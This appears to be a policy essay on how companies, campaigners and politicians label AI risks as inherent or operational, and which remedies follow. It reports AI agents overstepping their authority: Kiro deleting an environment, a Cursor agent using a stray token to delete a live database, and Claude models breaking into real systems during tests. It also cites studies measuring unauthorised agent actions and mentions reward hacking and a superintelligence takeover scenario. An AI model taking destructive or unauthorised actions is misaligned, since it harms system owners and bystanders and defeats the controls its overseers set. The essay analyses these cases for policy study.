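# Inherent or Operational: How Interested Parties Label AI Risks in Policy Debate

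## Inherent and operational risk, the parties, and the remedies they argue over

In debates about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), some people call a hazard inherent, meaning that it belongs to the technology and remains however careful anyone is. Others often call the same hazard operational, meaning that it comes from how particular people built, tested or ran a system, and that they could have done better. The label affects who gets blamed and which laws look sensible. A legislature that thinks a danger is avoidable will probably ask companies to take more care, while one that thinks it is unavoidable may ask them to stop. Companies, campaigners and politicians therefore have reasons to prefer one label over the other, regardless of which is accurate.

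### One outage, two descriptions

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as reading files, running commands and changing live systems. One hazard is that agents do things nobody authorised. In December 2025, Kiro, Amazon's agent for programmers, was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing arm. The Financial Times reported the incident from employees' accounts. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and its plan was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

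Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Someone had incorrectly set up a role, the set of permissions attached to an account, and the same mistake could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can have more access than anyone intended and also take a drastic step with it. The parties disagree about which of these facts to call the cause, and Amazon had a commercial interest in the answer. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, its leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use, and the company sells the agent by subscription. Even so, the role was misconfigured, and the rival wording isn't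 neutral either. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, complains that reports in which systems "decide" and agents "go rogue" make software sound like a disobedient employee and leave out how it got the power to do harm.

Researchers have since measured this hazard in controlled tests, and each side can cite the results. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping. Each task could be finished by permitted means, but the agent was also able to take a forbidden action. The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. Those who consider the risk inherent can point out that overstepping occurred with every combination of model, settings and surrounding software, at rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent. But the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped in 13.5 percent of runs inside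 one company's agent software and 18.9 percent inside another's, so some of the hazard depends on the deployer's choice of software. Agents also overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing, in 14.0 percent of runs compared with 21.6 percent when they did not. Because the agents chose when to ask, this is only a correlation, and requiring them to ask might have a smaller effect.

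In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the models best at completing tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs, far more than the weaker ones. Yet on 86 percent of the tasks they analysed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers kept a task only if trial runs had overstepped at least twice in eight attempts. They call the result a stress test. It is also unclear whether the hazard grows with ability. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping, but their four models were all fairly capable, which would make a trend harder to detect.

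### What the labels mean

Parties to this debate call a risk inherent when they claim that it comes from the technology, or from the only known way of building it, and would remain however careful people were. They call it operational when they claim that it comes from how people design, test, secure, deploy or use a system, and that better practice would remove it. Either claim about the risk's cause can be wrong.

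The same event can be labelled both inherent and operational. In August 2026 the developer Anthropic discussed incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, some of them after a misconfigured test environment left an internet connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and also to "two alignment issues", alignment being the match between a model's conduct and what people intend. When Anthropic later edited the transcript of one run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. The faulty set-up was therefore not the whole cause, although the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An alignment issue is still not necessarily an inherent risk, because better training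 might fix it, and how well a model is trained depends partly on the company.

Auditors and risk managers use "inherent" in a different sense from the policy debate, which makes misquotation easy. For them, inherent risk is the level of risk before an organisation does anything about it, and residual risk is what remains after its response, as the State of Tennessee's *Inherent vs. Residual Risk* explains. The Institute of Internal Auditors makes the same distinction in its standards, as quoted by the software vendor Fieldguide, whereas the international vocabulary ISO 31073 uses only the term "level of risk".

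An agent with access to live systems may carry a very high inherent risk in the auditor's sense, even if access limits and peer review remove almost all of it. Amazon could report this to its auditors and still publicly call the outage operational without contradicting itself. The policy sense of "inherent" is closer to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after an organisation's actual controls, however poor. But a risk that is inherent in the policy sense would remain even after the best controls available to anyone.

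### Inherent in what?

Speakers who call a hazard inherent often don't say what it is inherent in. People give at least four answers, and these lead to different remedies.

The most sweeping claim of inherent risk places the danger in intelligence above the human level. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, analysed a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. In MIRI's account, a system that surpasses human intelligence and has the wrong goals would seek control and resources at humanity's expense, so governments should together halt development or strictly regulate it before AI reaches that level. On this view, an agent that deletes a database is at most a warning sign, and tighter access controls would not address the main danger. The remedy is to limit how capable systems may become. But MIRI's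 claim is about a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so how far the danger is inherent in intelligence itself depends on whether anyone can find a way to give such a system the right ones.

A narrower answer is that the risk is inherent in present training methods. Developers train a model on data and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they discover much of what it has learned afterwards. Anthropic reports that defective training environments, in which a model can earn its reward by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The hazard would be operational if developers could find and repair every such defect. If some defects always remain, the hazard is inherent in the method, though not in AI as such, and the fitting remedy is a different method, or a halt until one exists.

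Other speakers have a competitive race in mind. A company that fears its rivals may cut testing short even though it would rather not. Anthropic distinguishes one company setting its own pace from coordinated pacing across the field, which would guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". Good procedure inside a single firm cannot remove this kind of hazard, but a rule that binds all the competitors could do so without changing the technology.

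Last, "inherent" can refer to one company's practice. In late April 2026 a Cursor coding agent, running on an Anthropic model, hit a credential problem while working for PocketOS, a small software firm. By Brinsa's account it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the firm's live database. The deletion took nine seconds, Information Age reports, and the firm's founder, Jeremy Crane, called such failures "not only possible but inevitable". That sounds like a verdict on the technology, but Crane's reason was that AI firms keep attaching agents to infrastructure without checking that the connections are safe. The failures are inevitable only for as long as the firms carry on in that way, which makes this an operational risk in strong language. Damages or an order to the firm would be enough. (Crane blamed AI firms in general, and where every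 firm behaves alike the complaint shades into one about the race.)

Some writers reject the search for a single location of risk. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harm arises when models, organisations and users interact, and that fixing one component may leave the harm in place. It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, after which the United States built a $14.5 billion flood control system around the levee that had failed, although depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. In practice this view is closer to the operational label, because much of the repair it calls for involves arrangements among people, but it does not support a developer's claim that a better-tested model is enough.

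### The parties and their stakes

The leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable models. The operational label lets them promise repairs and keep self-governance, meaning safety rules that a company writes, applies and can change itself. But it also implies that someone is at fault when a procedure fails, and an injured person may sue. The inherent label spreads responsibility more widely, and the rules that follow from it would bind competitors too, which leads critics to suspect regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. The developers disagree among themselves. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train safely and faces "significant liability", while the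 heads of Anthropic and OpenAI favoured slowing the whole field in a coordinated way.

Developers of open-weight models publish a system's trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and alter it, and they cannot recall what they have published. If the danger lies in the model itself, publication spreads it, and a legal limit on access to the weights would stop these developers from releasing models this way. Responsibility moves to whoever deployed the system if the danger comes from its use instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports critics' argument that rules aimed at models hold back research, competition and useful applications and do little to prevent harm.

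Chip makers sell to nearly everyone who trains a model, so a cap on training would cut their sales, while better access controls at Amazon would not. Huamani reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said "we don't need any new laws". Huang has also said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

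Pause campaigns want to halt advanced AI development, temporarily or permanently. They have no product to protect, but they would lose influence, donations and credibility if the hazards turned out to be ordinary engineering faults. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that predictions of catastrophe shape funding priorities in effective altruism, a movement that finances much work on AI risk. The campaigners' beliefs may well come before these interests, since people who already believe that AI will kill everyone are the most likely to join a campaign against it.

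Treating AI risk as operational creates work for safety researchers and outside evaluators, because somebody has to test the models and inspect the procedures. The plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September 2026 would give evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. But evaluators depend on the companies for that access, and some safety researchers work for the companies. If the danger is inherent in greater intelligence, passing a test is weaker evidence of safety, and an evaluator's most useful finding may be that development should stop.

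Politicians answer for both accidents and lost growth. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) contrasts President Donald Trump, who warned that tighter safety rules could hand China an advantage, with Barack Obama and Kamala Harris, who demanded public oversight. Timing also matters to politicians. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports experts' fears that the chance to regulate in the United States was closing ahead of the midterm elections. Politicians can leave companies to fix a hazard they call operational, but if they call it inherent, they have to explain why the government still permits the activity.

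### The remedies

Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, defendants pay even if they took reasonable care. Neither rule forbids anything in advance, but the prospect of paying may change what a company does.

Licensing requires official approval before an activity starts or a product goes on sale. The regulator can attach conditions, refuse a licence or withdraw one. The European Union's AI Act partly resembles licensing. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it requires risk assessment before certain systems reach the market, but largely relies on providers to carry it out themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an arrangement between licensing and self-governance, in which a standards body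 would test models and industry would probably have to fund it.

A moratorium halts an activity for a fixed period or until stated conditions are met, for instance until developers can demonstrate that they control what they build. If nobody can meet a condition, the halt becomes permanent.

A prohibition is a ban with no built-in end, so lawmakers must repeal it before the activity can resume. It can apply to only some uses of a technology. The AI Act, for example, bans some uses of AI in particular contexts but leaves the underlying models legal. A legislature can support such a ban without believing that AI is inherently dangerous.

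According to a common account of the debate, each party chooses the label that supports the remedy it prefers. Developers call a risk "operational" because a fixable fault calls for better practice, and perhaps damages, but leaves them in business. Pause advocates call it "inherent" because only a danger that no care can remove seems to justify a halt. If this account is right, a speaker's interests should predict which label the speaker uses. They do in Amazon's case, but less well in Anthropic's, where the developer applied an operational label to its own incidents and then insisted that it was not the whole explanation.

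## How a label leads to a remedy, and the steps it skips

Anyone who expects developers to call AI risks "operational" and pause advocates to call them "inherent" is assuming that each label leads to a particular remedy. To get from the label to a remedy, a listener has to decide what caused the harm, who could have prevented it, who is responsible, and what the law should do about it. Speakers seldom spell out these steps, and each depends on a premise that may be false. If the premises change, the same label can support a quite different law.

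### What a frame contains

Communication scholars call this sort of selective description framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, combined scattered uses of the word into one definition. Framing an event means selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

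Either AI label can appear in a frame with all four parts. In a full inherent frame, the problem is that companies are building systems nobody can control, the cause is the technology or the training method, the moral judgment is that carrying on is reckless, and the remedy is for governments to halt the work. In a full operational frame, the problem is that an agent has wrecked a live system, the cause is that someone misconfigured its permissions, the moral judgment is that this was careless, and the remedy is for the company to check permissions properly. But as Entman notes, a frame need not have all four. On their own, the words "inherent" and "operational" give only the cause, and the audience fills in the rest from what it already believes.

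Amazon went a little further in its reply to the Kiro outage. By saying "user error", it named a cause and made a mild judgement, and by saying "not AI", it steered readers away from any remedy aimed at agents. Omissions can matter as much as what a speaker says. Entman writes that before the Gulf War, American news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's aggression, immediate war or sanctions with war likely later. It left out negotiation because no prominent politician was arguing for it. Licensing could drop out of view in the same way, without anyone having argued against it, if the only options discussed are better company practice and a complete halt.

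Entman allows that framing can be unconscious as well as conscious. For example, an engineer who spends all day on access permissions may well see a permissions fault first.

To show how much a description can matter, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, support fell to 22 percent. The parallel with AI labels is imperfect. Saving 200 of 600 people and losing 400 are the same outcome, whereas calling a risk "inherent" makes a different factual claim from calling it "operational". Someone who is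 told, correctly, that no amount of care can remove a danger may be reasoning well in wanting stricter law.

### Four stories about a cause

The political scientist Deborah Stone studied the causal part of such descriptions in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), which sorts the stories people tell about public problems into accident, intention, inadvertence and mechanical cause. A textbook chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*, illustrates each type, drawing on a later edition of Stone's work. Floods and hurricanes are accidents because they are nobody's fault. Cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm are an example of intention. Inadvertence covers the unintended results of well-meant policies, such as a 2001 American schools law that was meant to close achievement gaps but encouraged teachers to teach to the test.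 Mechanical causes include things with no will of their own that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain results, and officials who apply a rule rigidly instead of using their judgement.

Either label can go with any of the four stories, although the inherent label may seem to belong with accident and the operational label with inadvertence. Amazon's account does fit inadvertence, because someone set up the role on purpose without wanting an outage.

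| Causal story | With the label "inherent" | With the label "operational" |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The technology failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen | A freak coincidence defeated sound procedures |
| Mechanical cause | Training gave the model a harmful tendency, and the model acted on it | The agent carried out a faulty instruction exactly as written |
| Inadvertence | The developer released the system without realising that the danger would remain | An engineer gave the agent too much access by mistake |
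| Intention | The developer knew the danger would remain and released the system anyway | Managers knew the checks were inadequate and skipped them to save money |

Blame depends much more on the story told about a hazard's cause than on the label. A developer who calls a hazard inherent may be describing an accident in which nobody is at fault. A pause advocate can use the same word to describe something close to intentional harm, in which companies went ahead despite the warnings. They disagree about almost everything that follows from the label.

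Language models fit awkwardly under mechanical cause, the category that seems natural for software, because developers do not fully choose what training produces. If a model learned to cheat from a defective training environment, its conduct has a mechanical cause, but the developer's part in it may be inadvertent.

In Stone's view, people who argue over causes are also arguing over power. In a passage from a 2002 book, quoted by Warnement (2015) in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, Stone describes such conflicts as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" and says causal theories in politics are "neither right nor wrong". That view works well for the choice among several real causes, and the Kiro outage had at least two. It works less well for the claim that a hazard is inherent, meaning that no amount of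 care would remove it. That claim is a prediction, and it is wrong if someone finds a precaution that works.

A hazard can also move from one label to the other as knowledge improves. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's types to newspaper coverage of measles after the vaccine arrived. Reporters at first treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they wrote about people who did not understand the value of vaccination and officials who cut budgets without realising that disease would spread. The vaccine had made measles preventable, so people could be blamed for failing to prevent it. An inherent AI risk could likewise become operational if researchers found a reliable way to control it.

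### Picking one cause out of several

Most harms have more than one cause, and whoever applies a label picks one of them. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency system sent out a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *Developing Causal Stories* reports that a person's mistake triggered the alert, while officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the system. Either label, human failure or technical failure, would be accurate about part of the incident.

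The law still leaves speakers to choose which condition to call the cause. A court normally holds a defendant liable only if it finds that the injury would not have happened but for what the defendant did, and several conditions can pass that test at once. In the Kiro outage, both the misconfigured role and the agent's drastic plan might pass it. A speaker who moves from a label to a cause therefore assumes, without saying so, that the condition they name is the one policy ought to address.

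Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how ordinary people make this selection. Fifty participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts after a user told it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. They also blamed the AI more, rating its blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

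Another experiment varied how much the user specified. When the user ordered the hacking, the ratings reversed, with the user at 82 for causation and the AI at 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the AI was again rated much higher. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants seem to have based their ratings on who chose the harmful method.

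When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants judged it highly causal, although it was furthest from the harm, and lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. A company that sells an agent can therefore benefit from an account that mentions only the customer and the software. Amazon was unusual because it both made and used Kiro, so "user error" still placed the blame within the company, but not on the product.

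These experiments used one invented crime and online participants from Britain and the United States, who read an explicit account of what each party had contributed. After a real incident, people often dispute those contributions. Still, the results suggest that people will reach different verdicts after reading "the agent decided to delete the environment" than after reading "an engineer let the agent delete the environment", even when both sentences are true.

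### Who could have prevented it, and who should have

Even when no amount of care can remove a danger, it may still be possible to prevent the harm by not carrying out the activity. A company that cannot make a system safe can usually still decline to release it. Calling a risk inherent implies that the operator was not at fault for how it ran the system, but leaves open whether anyone should have been running it at all. A speaker who uses "inherent" as an excuse must also assume that the activity was going to happen anyway, for instance because a rival would have released something similar.

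The operational label has the opposite difficulty, since it tends to leave too many people who could have prevented the harm. For the Kiro outage, they include the engineer who set up the role, the colleagues who let the agent work unattended, the managers who set a target for weekly use, and the designers who could have made the agent ask before deleting anything. Being able to prevent a harm does not by itself make someone responsible for it. Responsibility also depends on whether they could have foreseen the harm, whether they had the authority to act, and whether the burden of preventing it would have outweighed the benefit.

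Court cases already involve this kind of sorting. Carro and Lagnado discuss two American teenagers who died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, and whose families sued the companies that made the systems. The researchers point out that one could also ask about parental oversight and the authorities responsible for protecting minors. Considering the role of parents and authorities doesn't clear the companies, but a defendant would have an obvious reason to bring it up.

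People who work on AI also find responsibility hard to assign. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023. Assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society was one of four difficulties that led the professionals to rely on frames. The paper also reports a running disagreement over whether an AI system is an ordinary software tool or something more like a mind. Somebody who thinks of an agent as a tool will presumably hold its user responsible, and so lean towards the operational label. Many of these people use frames to cope with a confusing subject, so it is risky to infer a commercial motive from the label alone.

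### From responsibility to remedy

If everyone agrees that a company was at fault, it may seem natural that the company should put things right, as Amazon did when it introduced peer review. According to Warnement's summary, Stone observed that causal stories assign blame and also make certain people look like the legitimate "fixers" of a problem. The operational label can do both to the same company, because its engineers made the mistake and also know the system best.

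To get from calling a risk "operational" to recommending self-governance, a speaker must assume that companies will take enough care without outside compulsion. But a lapse is also a reason to stop trusting whoever committed it. In aviation, crashes and near misses largely come from operational failings, such as errors in flying, maintenance or air traffic control. Governments license pilots, certify aircraft and inspect carriers rather than leave airlines to regulate themselves, because these failings are preventable and passengers cannot check whether anyone is preventing them.

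An inherent risk does not by itself justify a ban, as explosives show. Explosives are useful because they explode, so the hazard is part of the product, and some danger remains however carefully people handle them. Governments ban some uses and some users, but they let mining and demolition firms buy and use explosives under strict conditions. Someone who wants to ban a technology because its risk is inherent must also argue that the danger left after all reasonable precautions outweighs the benefit. They also need some reason to think that a ban would work, since it could make matters worse by shifting the activity to careless operators.

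Policy does not always follow the prevailing causal story either. Stone associated inadvertent causes with liberal explanations of social problems and intentional causes with conservative ones. Newspaper coverage of measles shifted over time towards intentional causes, with reports of people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation about vaccines. According to *Measles, Media and Memory*, policy moved in the opposite direction, as the federal government expanded its role in overseeing and providing vaccination and states expanded local authority to require it. This is only one disease, and newspapers are only one influence on lawmakers, but an observer who relied on the popular causal story here would have predicted the wrong kind of law.

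Writers on AI also draw different remedies from similar beliefs about the danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared MIRI's case for a global "off switch" with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms such as bias and surveillance. MIRI and some critical scholars both think that ordinary good practice cannot remove the danger. MIRI therefore wants central control, but those scholars doubt that government can help, because they think AI's harms run so deep in society that reform is futile. DAIR itself is less fatalistic and wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems. Andreessen takes an extreme operational view, arguing that more technology can solve any material problem and treating regulation as an obstacle. Aviation regulators also believe that engineers can fix most faults, but they still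 inspect the engineers' work.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows which facts the labels leave out. Suppose an activity brings a benefit of 100, and an accident would do harm of 2,000. Without precautions, the chance of an accident is 10 percent. Full precautions cost 30 and lower that chance to 1 percent. The remaining 1 percent is the irreducible risk, *f*, which no available precaution can remove.

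Without care, the expected harm is 10 percent of 2,000, or 200. That exceeds the benefit, so the activity loses 100 on average. With care, the expected harm drops to 20, and the activity nets 100 − 30 − 20 = 50. It is worth permitting as long as people take the precautions.

Now raise *f* to 6 percent and leave everything else alone. Even with perfect care the expected harm is 120, and the activity nets 100 − 30 − 120 = −50. The break-even point is the value of *f* at which the expected harm uses up all the benefit that remains after paying for care:

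*f* = (100 − 30) / 2,000 = 3.5 percent.

| Net value of the activity | *f* = 1% | *f* = 3.5% | *f* = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without care | −100 | −150 | −200 |
| With care | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Activity forbidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the size of *f*, care costs 30 and prevents expected harm of 180, so an engineer who recommends better procedures is right in all three columns. When *f* is 6 percent, though, better procedures reduce the loss without eliminating it, so forbidding the activity is better still.

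The labels are a poor guide to these results, because whether an activity is worth permitting depends on the size of *f* relative to the benefit and the harm, not on the share of the risk that is inherent. When *f* is 6 percent, the total risk without care is 15 percent, of which 9 points are avoidable. A developer could truthfully describe that risk as mostly operational, yet the activity would still not be worth permitting. Another activity with the same benefit and possible harm might have only an irreducible risk of 1 percent. Its risk would be entirely inherent, but its net benefit would be 80, with no reason to spend anything on care.

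How to regulate is a separate matter, and it turns on who will take care. Suppose the company collects the whole benefit while strangers suffer the whole harm. With precautions it makes 70, and without them it makes 100. It therefore gains 30 by being careless, at an expected cost to other people of 180. If *f* is 1 percent and some companies are careful while others are not, the activity as a whole breaks even only when two-thirds of them take care. Now add an inspector who costs 10 for each company and makes sure that all of them do. The activity then nets 40 per company, which beats trusting them unless more than about 93 percent would have been careful anyway. Two people could agree completely about the technology and still disagree about inspection, because one of them thinks better of companies. (Making companies pay for accidents would also change their incentives, though under negligence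 a careful company would not owe the remaining 20, and under strict liability it would.)

In practice the regulator does not know *f*. Twenty careful runs without an accident are weak evidence that *f* is below the break-even point. If the runs are independent, such a record would occur about 82 percent of the time when *f* is 1 percent, and about 29 percent of the time when *f* is 6 percent. The value of *f* can also fall as methods improve, which is one reason someone might favour a moratorium over a permanent prohibition.

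This kind of calculation works badly for some harms, especially extinction. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 2,000, the break-even *f* falls to 0.7 percent, and an activity with an *f* of 1 percent is no longer worth permitting. The tolerable risk shrinks towards zero as the figure for the harm grows, so the answer depends on the number somebody chooses for the loss of everyone. The calculation also assumes that one person's gain can offset another's loss, but most of the people at risk never agreed to that exchange, and nobody would survive to compensate them. Nor could anyone estimate *f* from a record of past accidents, because an accident of this kind could happen only once.

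## Why developers call hazards operational

In the worked example, hiring an inspector was worthwhile unless nearly every company would have been careful anyway. A developer that calls a hazard operational and says it is dealing with the problem is in effect claiming to be careful without an inspector. The claim may be true, but developers also have commercial reasons to make it.

### What a developer gains

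One benefit to developers of calling hazards operational is that it saves time. Licensing would make a company wait for approval while rivals, who copy each innovation within months, catch up. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto that Mark Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If safety depends on careful engineering, the company can do that work and decide for itself when the product is ready.

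The company also gets to write the rules. An essay in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, urges AI companies to regulate themselves. It quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says that companies adopt voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". Gavoor says this as a supporter of self-regulation, which he thinks offers the best prospect of protecting the public without stifling innovation. He complains that legislation moves slowly and that regulatory text goes out of date faster than the technology it covers. Yet the essay concedes that standards and professional codes can never eliminate the risks of a new technology.

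The operational label reassures customers. A firm deciding whether to give an agent access to its systems would rather hear that the last accident came from a permission setting, which it can check, than that nobody knows how to control agents. Investors also prefer it because a faulty procedure threatens next quarter's sales much less than a faulty product does.

Developers can also shift blame away from the model, as Amazon did in its reply to the Kiro outage. Anthropic did something similar in a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. Another company had set up the faulty test environment.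 Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic's public account of 31 August named two alignment issues alongside the security failure, so legislators, who could impose licensing, received the more purely operational version. That looks strategic, though a company still working out what had happened might have made the same mistake in good faith.

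### Zuckerberg and Huang in September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk supported the idea, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. Zuckerberg replied on 15 September in a post on X, arguing that each company already has enough reason to be safe and can act without waiting for the others.

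Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs have two incentives to make their models safe. The first is competition, since people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, and a lab that neglects alignment will lose customers to one that doesn't. The second is the "significant liability" that labs face if their models cause harm. He offered Meta as evidence that such incentives work, saying it had delayed Muse, its AI agent, by several months to improve safety and security, without first calling on anyone else to do the same. He added that other labs could copy Meta by hiring independent evaluators and committing most of their computing power to serving people. He warned against racing instead towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

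The Muse delay counts for something because delays cost money. It shows a company acting on a hazard that it had noticed and that might have driven away its own customers. Competition protects everyone else much less. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer to finish a task, the customer gets the result and may never learn how the agent produced it. Liability is supposed to cover the stranger, but only if the stranger can trace the harm, win in court and collect from a company able to pay. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the August manifesto appeared, so these incentives had not prevented a recent failure at Meta itself.

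Zuckerberg's own manifesto also makes it harder to believe that each lab can set its own pace. In it, he wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, a lab that does not give them substantial computing power to do so "will inherently fall behind". He proposed that labs devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive and use the rest, a large majority, for people's own goals. This is compatible with his September advice, but how much is enough depends on how much rivals use, which no single lab controls.

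Jensen Huang spoke at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference, on the same day as Zuckerberg's post. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). *«Нам не нужны новые законы»* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Huang described safety as an engineering task and told companies not to release a product they were unsure of. Huang accepted that a company should pause when it finds a product unsafe and called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

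Huang's advice depends on a company knowing when to be unsure, which Anthropic's experience suggests can be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not learn until August that an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model had carried out a fourth break-in in January. Anthropic therefore had no reason to apply Huang's rule to that incident for about seven months.

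Both men had a stake in the outcome. Huang sells chips to the labs, and Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, interprets Zuckerberg's stance as that of a company trying to catch up. A coordinated slowdown could leave Meta behind. The leading labs are open to the same suspicion, though, since a slowdown might protect their position.

### Meta's manifesto

Zuckerberg's August manifesto only partly fits the operational label, because it treats the danger of a single dominant superintelligence as inherent. He rejects the view that AI's dangers are about technology and that engineers, given enough time, could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. People's values conflict, he argues, so no technical solution could make one system good for everyone. His remedy is to spread the technology so widely that people, companies and their agents keep one another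 in check. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, that centralisation worried him more than the specific risks other people were discussing.

This argument suits Meta, which plans to offer personal agents, including free versions, to billions of people and announced in the same manifesto that it would resume releasing open-weight models. The argument also makes caution look dangerous, because the manifesto's worst case is a lab training a powerful model and keeping it to itself, even for responsible reasons.

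Zuckerberg's remedies for particular hazards are mostly operational and designed to avoid delaying releases. He wants labs to give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) so that officials can fix weaknesses in critical systems before the finished model comes out. To counter biological weapons, he would control physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

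Waiting for examples is sensible when the early cases are small, as they might be with a new kind of fraud, but not when the first case could be an epidemic. The manifesto allows that taking longer to deal with new risks may sometimes be right, but the circumstance it gives is that American labs are more than a few months ahead of foreign ones. How much care a lab can take would then depend on its rivals' progress as well as on the size of the hazard.

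On loss of control, Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust an agent with their private affairs unless it serves their interests. If billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, he concludes, labs must have solved the problem of aligning agents with individuals. But widespread trust does not show that an agent is trustworthy, because billions of people can rely on a product with a fault that none of them can see. An agent that faithfully serves its owner may also harm other people, so the argument still needs the checks and balances to work.

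The manifesto announced one new safeguard inside Meta. Its board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg said that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. This adds a second reviewer, but Meta would still be governing itself. The manifesto acknowledges that Meta's founder controls the company, and a controlling shareholder can ordinarily replace directors.

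### How a safety framework works

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. Usually, once a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company must have stronger safeguards in place. This design assumes that adequate safeguards exist or that the company can develop them in time. A framework can allow for this assumption being false only if it also includes an instruction to stop.

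Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first sets thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of them since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but Anthropic both sets these thresholds and trains the models that approach them.

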